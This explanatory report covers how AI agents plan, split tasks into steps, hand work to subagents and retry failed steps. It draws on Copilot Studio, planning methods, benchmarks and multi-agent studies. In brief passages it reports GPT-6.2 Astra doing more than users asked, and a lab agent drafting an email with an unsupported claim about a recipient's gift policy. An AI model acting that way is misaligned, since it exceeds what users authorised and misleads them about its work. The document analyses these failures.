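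OpenAI is still teaching its models to plan by giving them practice tasks. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, October 6, 2026) describes a project with a contract-software company that turns real contracting work into training tasks. One aim is for the model to check that its work meets the original requirements, which would catch a booking for 3 April.

Early evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. Mowshowitz finds that it often misjudges what the user wants and tends to do more than the user asked. Yet the same article quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, against 9.3% for the next best model, partly because it asked permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks. Both findings could be right, since an agent can ask permission before acting and still misjudge what the user wants.

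## How does Copilot Studio build and run a plan?

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents that do a company's work, such as answering customers or matching invoices to orders. A language model does the planning, as in Operator, but it chooses among parts that the agent's builder has named and described in ordinary English. Operator's users couldn't edit its planning, which was mostly in the model's weights. A Copilot Studio builder can change the plan by rewording a description, or can script a decision instead of leaving it to the model.

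### From a message to a plan

Microsoft calls its standard planning method generative orchestration. Microsoft's guide describes an orchestrator, a language model that takes in a message, works out what the user wants and returns an ordered list of steps. A separate program then runs the steps. The orchestrator can use four kinds of component:

- Topics are scripted dialogues, such as one for resetting a password.
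- Tools perform operations, such as looking up an order or sending an email.
- Knowledge sources are documents and databases that the agent can search but not change.
- Other agents can take over part of the job.

If a user writes "open a new account and send me the details", the orchestrator runs the steps for both requests in turn. The builder doesn't have to script that combination, but must provide a component for each request, and the first component must return whatever the second needs.

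Suppose a company has an events agent with two tools, and an employee writes, "Find somewhere in Leeds for 40 people on 14 March and put a hold on it." The plan might look like this (the example and its layout are invented):

```
1. Find Venue
     city:      "Leeds"      from the message
     guests:    40           from the message
     date:      "14/03"      from the message, reformatted
     returns:   venue_id, name, price
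2. Hold Venue
     venue_id:  output of step 1
     date:      "14/03"      from the message, reformatted
     phone:     missing, so ask the user
     returns:   reference number
```

According to Microsoft's FAQ page on the method, the orchestrator fills inputs from the last ten turns of the conversation and asks the user about anything missing or unclear. It writes the question from the input's name and description, so it can write a better question for an input called "phone number" than for one called "param3". The builder can also restrict an input to a list of values or check it with a formula. Such a check would reject a vague date such as "mid-March" but accept 3 April, the wrong date that Operator failed to catch.

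Microsoft's hands-on lab *Orchestration with Copilot Studio* shows how much the input descriptions matter. A user asks for the accounts in Texas. The search tool's description specifies a two-letter state code in capitals, so the orchestrator sends "TX", whereas a search for "Texas" would have found nothing. The user then asks for all the details "on them", and the orchestrator calls a second tool four times, once for each account it found.

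A language model does this kind of conversion, so a good description makes the right value likely but can't guarantee it. The lab goes too far in calling the conversion "deterministic" when the descriptions are good.

### How a vague description misdirects the plan

The orchestrator uses each component's name, description, inputs and outputs to plan. Suppose the events agent gets a third tool, which finds meeting rooms in the company's offices. The builder calls it "Find Space" and describes it as "Finds a place for an event." The employee's request for "somewhere in Leeds" now matches this tool at least as well as "Find Venue". The orchestrator picks "Find Space", and the tool returns the staff canteen, which holds 50 and is free on 14 March.

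No step has failed, so nothing triggers a retry. If the hold tool accepts the canteen's ID, the agent will reserve the canteen for the forty-guest party.

A better name, such as "Find Office Meeting Room", would probably fix this. According to both the guide and the lab, names matter more than descriptions. The lab recommends changing the name first, then the description, and only then adding instructions that tell the agent which tool to use. The guide also recommends removing tools the agent doesn't need, because overlapping descriptions can cause it to try several things at once. In this example, it might reserve both the canteen and a real venue.

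Builders can find such mistakes in the test panel, which shows the chosen components and the values sent to them. The lab also recommends a "Get rationale" button, which explains the plan in plain English. The recorded values are better evidence than this explanation, because a model's explanation can be convincing without giving the real reason for its choice.

### Three levels of freedom

Under classic orchestration, the model does no planning: a phrase in the user's message triggers a topic, which follows the branches the builder drew. Under standard generative orchestration, the model chooses the components and their order, but a topic still runs as written once it starts.

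Enhanced Task Completion gives the model more freedom by replacing the orchestrator with what Microsoft calls a reasoning loop. In this loop, which is essentially the ReAct loop, the model plans, calls a tool, observes the result and decides whether the task is complete. The lab, which dates from about May 2026, lists the setting as experimental and not yet supported for production use.

In the lab's first test, the user asks for a gift for the main contact at Litware, an invented customer. The gift must suit both the company's gift policy and the contact's local weather. The agent looks up the contact and her city, reads the policy, checks the city's weather and suggests gifts. A plan written in advance could also do this by passing the city from one step to the next. The loop has a clearer advantage if the contact's record has no city, because the model can respond by looking for it elsewhere.

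Microsoft's descriptions of standard orchestration don't quite agree. According to the lab, it picks one component per turn and typically stops after each tool call. But the guide describes plans with several steps, and the lab's example makes four calls in one turn. According to a November 7, 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, standard orchestration makes several isolated model calls per turn, replies within seconds, and returns to the user as soon as a step needs input. The main difference is probably whether the model reconsiders the plan after each result.

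The loop can also write and run small programs. When the lab's user asks for a table as an Excel file, the agent has no tool for that, so it runs a short script. Even if a builder gives this agent only three tools, it can do more than those tools allow, and the lab advises builders to consider whether that suits their purpose.

Switching on the loop gave the model more freedom but disabled topics (the builder's scripted dialogues), child agents (described below), evaluation and the usual activity history. Builders could still open individual steps in the test panel to see a tool's inputs and outputs.

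The model also decides when it has finished. After suggesting gifts, the lab's agent drafts an email to the contact. The lab's checklist for the draft includes a statement that her employer's policies don't prevent her from accepting a gift. The only policy document in the lab's setup belongs to the sender's company, so the agent has no basis for that statement unless it found her employer's rules in old emails. Nothing in the loop would detect the unsupported claim.

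On August 3, 2026, Microsoft made a similar design generally available as a new harness alongside the standard one. According to Microsoft's *New and improved*, agents on this harness plan steps and adjust them as they go instead of relying on predefined paths. Microsoft renamed the harness from GitHub Copilot to Microsoft Copilot on October 28 (Microsoft, 2026).

### What happens after a failed step

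Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now* (2026) quotes Microsoft's comparison of the harnesses, which has a row on recovering from problems. Together with the guide and the lab, it gives this picture:

| Method | Documented behavior | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Classic topics | The agent follows the paths the builder made | What happens if the builder made no path for the failure |
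| Standard orchestration | The agent follows the builder's paths and asks the user about missing details | Whether the model sees an error and plans again |
| Enhanced Task Completion | The model observes each result and decides whether to continue | How it handles a failed call, and how many times it may try |
| Microsoft Copilot harness | "Retries and finds alternative paths automatically" | Which errors it retries, how often, and whether it first checks if the action already happened |

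These gaps hardly matter for a search, but an automatic retry could pay the boathouse deposit twice, and an "alternative path" could mean paying another deposit at the gallery. Until Microsoft specifies the rule, a builder should assume that the agent may repeat any action it can take.

Standard orchestration can also miss tool failures. According to the guide, builders should test their tools thoroughly because the orchestrator treats them as reliable functions. If the venue database is down and the search tool returns an empty list, the orchestrator can't distinguish this from a successful search that found nothing, and the agent may well report that Leeds has no venues. The tool needs to return an explicit error, although the guide doesn't explain what the orchestrator does with one.

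Microsoft says that if its filters detect malicious instructions in a trigger's data or a tool's output, Copilot Studio blocks execution and shows an error on the activity map.

None of this shows how often the agents recover from failures. Microsoft published a bar chart of the new harness's gains over the standard one in areas such as using several tools, but Lubenheimer points out that it has no scale, baseline or definition of the tests. According to the FAQ page, human reviewers assess the orchestrator's plans, but the page gives no scores. A loop probably recovers from more failures than a fixed list does, since the failures at least reach the model, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

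### Agents that start without a message

An agent can also start on a schedule or in response to an event. In the FAQ page's example, an agent checks for duplicate accounts whenever a sales table receives a new entry and reconciles any it finds. The orchestrator bases its plan on the event's data, the instructions attached to the trigger and the agent's general instructions.

When an event triggers the agent, nobody is waiting to answer questions. The FAQ page describes follow-up questions for conversations but gives no equivalent for events, so the builder should decide in advance whether the agent will stop, use a default or alert a person when a detail is missing. The builder must also ensure that the agent's own changes don't trigger it again.

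Permissions are a second concern. According to the FAQ page, agents with event triggers and the tools they call use only the builder's credentials. If the builder can edit every customer account, the agent may be able to edit them too, whoever caused the event.

### Passing work to other agents

Copilot Studio has two main kinds of subagent. A child agent exists inside its parent and has its own instructions and tools. A connected agent is a separate, published agent that others can call. Splitting an agent this way leaves fewer tools to choose from at each decision, which reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one.

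The parent agent gives a child agent its task as a sentence. In the lab, the user asks for the job title of "the primary contact of the 2nd one". The parent identifies that person and asks its contact agent for the job title of Nancy Anderson at Adventure Works. The child chooses its own tool and returns a short summary, which the parent uses in its reply.

This is flexible, but it makes the parent agent's mistakes hard to see. If the parent had picked the wrong company, the child would have received a clear request about the wrong person and answered it correctly. For agents outside Copilot Studio, the builder can choose to send the full conversation along with the task, so the receiving agent might notice the mistake. Microsoft warns that an agent not designed for a task may return incomplete or irrelevant answers, and recommends testing the handoffs.

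### Accounts and memory

In October 2026, Microsoft introduced agents that can hold a continuing role in an organization. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, describes them as belonging to the organization and remaining when individual employees leave. They have accounts, memory of a business process, and triggers that start their work on the newer harness.

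According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026), a supported agent can have its own Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile and a place in the organization chart, and can join Teams and Outlook with limited permissions. This should be safer than using a builder's credentials, if administrators keep the permissions narrow.

Process memory differs from the user memory Microsoft had already released in preview, which stores an individual's preferences and habits. An events agent with process memory might recall in March that the boathouse required a deposit last year. It might also recall the wrong capacity for the boathouse, and every later plan would then start from the same mistake.

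Moore calls these agents "digital teammates" that improve over time. Customers can test the accounts, triggers and memory, but having a memory doesn't show that an agent's results improve. A later update, *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026), more modestly presents October's features as an attempt to bring agents with real responsibilities "closer to reality".

### Fixed workflows around an AI planner

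Microsoft's guide recommends dividing an agent's work into three layers by risk. The model can freely plan low-risk work, such as answering questions and looking things up. For medium-risk work, it can prepare an action for a manager to approve, or act alone up to a set value. Payments, deletions and other critical or irreversible actions should follow a script, which the builder either hides from the planner or puts behind a confirmation.

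In the Leeds example, the model could search for venues and compare them, then call a fixed workflow to make the booking:

```
book_venue(venue_id, date, guests):
    if capacity(venue_id) < guests:       stop, "too small"
    if booking_exists(venue_id, date):    return that booking
    if deposit(venue_id) > 150:           wait for a manager
    pay deposit with key = venue_id + date
    if no reply:                          look up the booking,

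then alert a person
```

Ordinary code builds the key on the payment line from the venue and the date, so the key stays the same across attempts, whereas a key based on the model's own wording might change.

The workflow doesn't check whether the model chose the right venue or date, so it will book the wrong boathouse on the wrong day as long as the room is big enough. It also handles only the cases its builder foresaw. If the boathouse starts requiring proof of insurance, the workflow stops, while a model in a loop might find the certificate and attach it. Scripts also need upkeep. Microsoft's guide lists problems with older agents built entirely from topics, including many overlapping scripts, trouble with messages that contain two requests, and heavy maintenance whenever a business rule changes.

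The newer harness is both powerful and more expensive because it plans its own steps, according to *Copilot Studio's New Harness Plans Its Own Steps*. Lubenheimer says Microsoft charges for the model's tokens, for tool use and for the harness itself.

Builders who want to move an existing agent to the newer harness face this choice again. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience* gave no way to transfer an agent, and recommended the classic version to anyone who needed precise control over a conversation. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes an upgrade feature, now in preview, that builds a second agent next to the original. The feature copies the instructions and tools but not the knowledge sources, and it can rebuild topics as either workflows or skills. A workflow still runs in a fixed order, but a skill is mainly a file of written instructions for the model. If a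 refund topic that always checked the receipt first is rebuilt as a skill, the model might not always check it first.

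## How should a goal be broken into steps?

In a scripted workflow, the steps are fixed before the run starts, while a ReAct agent chooses each step as it goes. Other methods fall in between, and differ mainly in how far ahead the model plans and how much of the plan it reconsiders after an unexpected result.

A small travel task shows the difference. One guest at the Leeds party lives in Dublin and wants an agent to find a flight to Leeds on 13 March, find a flight home on 15 March, find a hotel, and write an itinerary that costs less than £400 in total. At the second step, the agent finds no flights home on 15 March. The next one leaves on 16 March, so the guest needs a hotel for three nights instead of two.

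### Four methods on the same trip

A ReAct agent handles this easily. It reads the empty result, searches again for 16 March, then looks for a three-night stay. But nothing makes it look ahead. The third night may push the trip over £400, and the agent might not notice until it adds up the costs at the end. By then, if it has been buying tickets as it goes, it will already have paid for the outbound flight.

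Planning one step at a time also means sending the whole record to the model at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up $P$ tokens and each step adds $r$ tokens to the record, a run of $k$ steps sends

$$kP + r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens to the model. With $P = 3{,}000$ and $r = 500$, five steps send 20,000 tokens and fifty steps send about 760,000.

The opposite approach is to write the whole plan first. In Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from 2023, the model writes a plan and then works through it, without tools. ReWOO, from the same year, adds tools. The model writes every tool call in advance and uses placeholders for results it doesn't have yet:

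```
E1 = search_flights("Dublin", "Leeds", "13 March")
E2 = search_flights("Leeds", "Dublin", "15 March")
E3 = search_hotels("Leeds", "13 March", nights=2)
answer = write_itinerary(E1, E2, E3, budget=400)
```

Ordinary code runs the searches, and a second model call writes the answer. The model receives no results until all the searches have finished, so it can't use one search's results to adjust the next. This guest therefore gets a hotel for two nights but no flight home.

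The usual fix is to replan when a call fails. The harness stops when the flight search returns nothing, and the model writes a new plan for the remaining steps, with a flight on 16 March and a third night. This works only if the harness detects the failure. Some flight searches return the nearest available date when the requested one has no flights. No call has failed, so the harness continues with the old plan and searches for a two-night stay, although the new flight date requires three nights.

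ADaPT (As-Needed Decomposition and Planning), also from 2023, splits a task only after the agent has failed at it:

```
solve(task, depth):
    if execute(task) succeeds:   return success
    if depth == max_depth:       return failure
    subtasks, logic = plan(task)       # joined by AND or OR
    return combine(logic, solve each subtask at depth + 1)
```

The agent first attempts the whole trip and reports failure at the missing flight. The planner then splits the trip into its four steps. The second step fails again, so the planner splits it into alternatives, such as another airport on 15 March or Leeds on 16 March. This method adds no work on easy tasks, but the agent repeats work on hard ones. The model also judges its own success, so ADaPT never splits a failed task that the model has marked as complete.

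Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, introduced Task-Decoupled Planning, which arranges subtasks in a graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means the second needs the first's result. A "supervisor" prompt generates the graph. A planner and an executor then work on each subtask, and are given only its description, the results it depends on and its own record. If something unexpected happens, the planner rewrites only that subtask's plan. The supervisor can revise the graph after each batch of subtasks.

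For this trip, the supervisor could easily treat the flight home and the hotel as independent, because the user gave dates for both. The flight subtask would replan and choose 16 March, but the hotel subtask wouldn't receive the new date and would find a room for two nights. The supervisor would have to detect the mismatch and add another hotel search. An arrow from the flight to the hotel would have prevented this, so the method depends heavily on the first draft of the graph.

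The table counts model calls for this example, assuming that the agent makes one search at a time and that every replan succeeds.

| Method | Calls with no surprise | Calls with the missing flight |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 4 | 5 |
| Whole plan, replanning on failure | 2 | 3 |
| ADaPT | 4 | 16 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | 15 | 22 |

More calls don't always mean more tokens. Task-Decoupled Planning makes many calls, but each one includes only a small part of the record.

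### What the experiments found

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) compared planning one step at a time with planning the whole task first, on questions that require several lookups in a database or Wikipedia. Both methods had the same tools, examples and models, and the whole-plan agent replanned only after a failed call. Accuracy was similar in most cases, but planning step by step generally used two to three times as many tokens. On one database test, GPT-5-mini got 91.2% right step by step, using 97,000 input tokens per question, and 90.1% right with a whole plan, using 21,000.

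The step-by-step agents were also more likely to get stuck. When each Wikipedia search could retrieve only one document, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call on 66.9% of questions working step by step, compared with 13.9% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suspect that rewriting the rest of the plan encourages the model to change its approach. One clear exception was Qwen3, an open-weight model, which scored higher on the Wikipedia questions step by step (61.5%) than with a whole plan (51.7%).

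These conditions suit planning ahead because the databases don't change during a run and a wasted search does no damage. Chen and colleagues think the right method depends on how predictable the environment is, but note that this experiment doesn't test that directly. They also warn that splitting a task more finely can hurt, because the instructions for a step may no longer match what the agent needs when it reaches that step.

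Li and colleagues tested Task-Decoupled Planning on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 simulated science experiments from ScienceWorld and 120 trips from the TravelPlanner benchmark. They compared it with ReAct and with Plan-and-Act, which writes a full plan and revises it in response to feedback.

| Test and model | Task-Decoupled | ReAct | Plan-and-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 72% | 57% |
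| HotpotQA, correct answers, GPT-4o | 69% | 73% | 48% |
| ScienceWorld, average reward, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| ScienceWorld, average reward, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| TravelPlanner, fully valid plans, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| TravelPlanner, fully valid plans, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The new method clearly beats Plan-and-Act on the first two tests and roughly ties with ReAct. The paper's headline saving of "up to 82%" of tokens is also relative to Plan-and-Act. That figure is for HotpotQA and counts only output tokens, so it leaves out the tokens used to resend the record. On ScienceWorld the saving was 70% to 75%. Li and colleagues give no such comparison with ReAct.

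The Task-Decoupled Planning paper reports that 85.9% of the answers its method delivered on HotpotQA with DeepSeek were correct, compared with 73.5% for ReAct. The paper's figures suggest that this gain comes mostly from selective answering, meaning that the method left more questions unanswered, although the paper rejects that explanation. Task-Decoupled Planning delivered 85 answers and got 73 right, while ReAct delivered 98 and got 72 right. The method found only one more right answer than ReAct, though giving no answer may be better than giving a wrong one.

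### Why nearly valid plans fail

On the TravelPlanner benchmark, Task-Decoupled Planning with DeepSeek produced only one valid trip out of 120, although it satisfied 60% of the common-sense constraints and 33% of the user's stated requirements.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent searches nearly four million records, including flights, restaurants and hotels, then writes an itinerary. Eight constraints are common sense, such as visiting cities in a sensible order and not eating at the same restaurant twice. Others come from the user, such as a budget or a hotel that accepts pets. A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint that applies. People wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes per plan.

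In the original tests, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 0.6% of requests. Even when it received all the necessary information in advance, it managed only 4.4%. In that easier version it satisfied 80.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. Simple multiplication predicts something close to this. If a plan has an 80.6% chance of satisfying each of eight independent constraints, the chance that it satisfies them all is

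$$0.806^8 \approx 0.18.$$

Real constraints also interact. If the Dublin guest's trip is £30 over budget, the agent can switch to a cheaper hotel, but that hotel might require a four-night minimum stay. In the easier version, the budget and minimum-stay constraints were among those GPT-4 handled worst, and both depend on the whole plan.

Newer models still have this problem, though much less severely. *PlanningBench* (2026), which scores plans against checklists, reports that GPT-5.4 passed 92% of individual checks but completed only 63% of tasks without an error.

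*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on a harder set of travel tasks. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median agent managed 6.6%. The GPT-5.6 agent met travelers' unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other type of check at least 86.7% of the time. A disabled traveler, for example, may need certain hotel facilities without listing them. Keeping better track of requirements would not fix most of these failures, because the agent first has to realize that the requirement exists.

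### Searching and checking

An agent can also consider several plans before choosing one. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, has the model propose several next steps, rate each partial plan and keep the best few. If a partial plan looks bad, the model backs up and tries another. For the trip, it could compare flying home from Leeds on 16 March with flying from Manchester on 15 March.

The number of model calls grows quickly. If the model keeps $b$ partial plans, proposes $k$ continuations of each and goes $d$ levels deep, it needs up to $bd$ calls to propose steps and $bkd$ to rate them. With $b = 5$, $k = 3$ and $d = 4$, that is up to 80 calls, compared with five for the ReAct agent. Xie and colleagues left Tree of Thoughts out of their tests because it would have cost too much.

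The search also depends on accurate ratings. Kambhampati and colleagues tried the method's main reasoning puzzle, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They found that the model's criticisms of its own attempts were often wrong, even though a simple arithmetic program can check the answer.

Later versions search over actions instead of thoughts. Chen and colleagues mention CheMatAgent, which searches over sequences of calls to 137 chemistry tools. Searching over actions is riskier than searching over thoughts because the agent often has to try an action to learn whether it works, and some actions, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket, can't be undone.

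Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using outside programs as judges, in a method they call LLM-Modulo:

```
objections = none
repeat until the budget runs out:
    plan = model(problem, objections)
    objections = everything the critics find wrong with plan
    if there are no objections:
        return plan
```

Each critic checks one aspect of the plan, such as its total cost or whether the flights exist. A plan that passes every critic is valid as far as their checks can show. The method fails when the model never proposes a valid plan, or when nobody has written a critic for something that matters. For the Dublin guest, a critic that compared the hotel dates with the flight dates would have caught the two-night booking under any of the four methods. Each extra attempt takes one model call, plus whatever computation the critics need.

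Checking and revising plans has worked well on TravelPlanner. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that stronger reasoning models raised the share of valid plans to about 10%, and that adding outside verifiers and critics raised it to about 65%. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% for a travel-planning framework that revises each plan up to eight times. That framework used GPT-4o, which produced no valid plans with Task-Decoupled Planning on trips from the same validation set. The two frameworks differ in many ways, so revision may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-4o was clearly capable of much better results than it got with Task-Decoupled Planning.

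TravelPlanner makes checking easy because it publishes its constraints, but developers can't write a critic for a need that the traveler hasn't mentioned and they haven't thought of themselves.

### Can a language model plan unaided?

LLM-Modulo came out of the argument that language models can't plan by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues pointed out that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning through the problem in a principled way. They thought the model was retrieving something close to a plan it had seen in training.

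Their best evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems without a worked example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved one. The new names didn't change the puzzle's logic and wouldn't have affected a classical planner.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that the many researchers who reported that models could plan had confused knowledge about planning with the ability to produce a plan that works. A model can easily list what a wedding needs, but dealing with conflicts between steps is difficult, such as when buying flowers uses up money needed for the hall. The models were also poor at checking solutions. On a puzzle similar to map coloring, letting GPT-4 criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct answers and kept going.

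Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, did much better. As described earlier, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals the best classical planner, even with random names. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the older tests. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps.

Retrieval could still explain some of this. In four of the eight types of problem, Gemini's written reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle behind the random names. But in the other four, where it never did, Gemini solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with the normal ones, which would be hard to do by retrieving old plans.

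The argument about constant time per token is also much weaker now. Gemini wrote considerably more reasoning for the disguised problems, so it spent more time on harder questions. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this reply, and objected that asking for written steps changes the original prompt. Their objection may be a good reason to doubt that a model can plan in a single pass, but it is a weak reason to doubt that a model can plan when it writes out its reasoning.

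Some models now gain much more from formal tools than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a method that uses PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. With this method, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the method.

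Current language models can plan unaided, at least on problems with a complete formal description, but classical planners still have some advantages. They often need only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models run on large clusters. Classical planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require of the language models.

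### Handing work to subagents

An agent can take decomposition further by giving a subtask to a subagent with its own context window. The Dublin guest's agent could send a subagent to compare forty hotels and get back two lines about the best one. The main agent doesn't read the other thirty-nine listings, which leaves more room in its context window for the rest of the trip. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar method called Context-Folding, in which an agent branches off to do a subtask and then replaces the record of that work with a short summary.

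A subagent's summary can leave out something important. Suppose the hotel is cheap because the booking is nonrefundable, and the subagent returns only the name and price. When the return flight moves to 16 March, nothing in the summary shows the main agent that changing the booking will cost money. Chen and colleagues cite research that found general-purpose summaries drop details that matter later, so the harness needs some information about what the later steps will require. It also needs a limit on how many subagents can start, since subagents that start others can multiply without end.

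A single agent with several sets of instructions may do as well as a team of specialist agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces the specialists with "skills" that one agent selects as needed. The single agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. Beyond a certain number of skills, it got worse at choosing between them, especially when they had similar meanings. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy helped. Copilot Studio's builders face a similar problem when two tools have overlapping descriptions.

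### When several agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
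- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other.

Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change from using the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
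|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%. The result depended most on whether the task divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. This arrangement raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

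Crafting requires steps to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

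The equal token budgets make this a fair comparison of designs, but they put teams at a disadvantage they may not have in practice. Centralized teams took about 28 turns per task and single agents about seven, so each team member had far fewer tokens to reason with. Teams might do better than they did here if a company were willing to pay for more tokens.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the agents' records, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

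Kim and colleagues also suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tests, but it comes from a statistical effect that lost significance in both of their stricter analyses. Their table also has exceptions, such as debating teams doing slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. A developer would do better to check whether the parts of a task are independent, and then test a team against one agent with the same budget.

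## When does retrying a failed step help?

Retrying a failed step helps if the next attempt can go differently and there is a way to tell whether it succeeded. If the step changes anything outside the agent, such as a bank balance, the agent also needs to know whether the attempt that seemed to fail actually worked.

### Six responses to a failure

An agent can respond to a failed step in six main ways. The cheapest come first.

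| Response | When it suits | Leeds example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same call after a wait | The service is busy or briefly down | The venue site replies "too many requests" |
| Revise the call | The error message explains the problem | The form rejects "03/14" as a date |
| Reflect and start again | The whole attempt failed, and starting over costs little | A program for the seating plan fails its tests |
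| Replan | The world differs from the plan | Another customer has taken the boathouse |
| Return to a checkpoint | The agent has damaged its own work | The agent has overwritten the guest list |
| Hand over to a person | The agent lacks a fact or a permission | Nobody can look up the payment online |

Some failures are easy to identify. For example, an overloaded web service usually returns error 429 or 503, often with a time to wait. Many harnesses retry after these errors without involving the model, waiting longer after each failure. A long outage looks like a short one at first, so even these retries need a limit.

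In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. When a service clearly reported that it had not carried out a request, the agents duplicated an action in only 0.4% of runs.

Replanning is harder than retrying because the agent has to work out which of its beliefs was wrong. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no response fully repaired the fault, and new plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

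### What extra attempts add

Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier stops the agent at the first right result. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is one minus the chance that they all fail:

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, this is 93.6%. The agent often stops early, so it needs only 1.56 attempts on average.

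Perfect verifiers are rare outside benchmarks, which can inspect a simulated shop or database in ways that a real agent often can't. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right result but also accepts a wrong one with probability $a$. The agent tries again only after a rejection, which has probability $r = (1-p)(1-a)$ on each attempt. Within $k$ attempts, the possible outcomes are

$$P(\text{right}) = p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},$$

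$$P(\text{wrong but accepted}) = (1-p)\,a\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},$$

$$P(\text{nothing accepted}) = r^k.$$

If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong results, three attempts give a right result 81.5% of the time, a wrong but accepted one 16.3% of the time, and no accepted result 2.2% of the time.

More attempts would barely help. Even with no limit, the agent would get a right result only 83.3% of the time, because each attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong result. A stricter verifier would help more. If it accepted only 10% of wrong results, three attempts would give a right result 89.4% of the time.

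A good verifier matters most when a step is hard. With $p = 0.2$ and the lenient verifier, more than half of the accepted results would be wrong, no matter how many attempts the agent made.

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often a verifier accepts the agent's mistakes, because overall accuracy can hide this. If 90% of results are right, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no mistakes. A second model may also make the same mistake as the agent. If the boathouse's website gives the wrong capacity, another model that reads the same page will approve the booking.

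### Why attempts tend to fail together

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In practice, a model given the same instructions tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For example, a model might average 60% on a benchmark by solving half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Three attempts with a perfect verifier would then solve 82.8% of tasks on average, not the 93.6% given by the formulas. If the model always solved 60% of the tasks and never solved the rest, retrying would add nothing.

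In two experiments, repeated runs of the same task usually had the same outcome. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 three times on each of 82 engineering tasks, using a method that succeeded 78% of the time. All three runs had the same outcome on 90% of tasks, compared with the roughly 49% expected if every run had an independent 78% chance of success. Li ran 868 test cases twice under identical conditions, and in 96% of them the agent duplicated an action in both runs or in neither.

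Retries within a single run are probably even more alike than attempts in separate runs, because the record still contains the reasoning that led to the first failure. A retry is more likely to succeed if the agent has learned something new or a different model makes the attempt.

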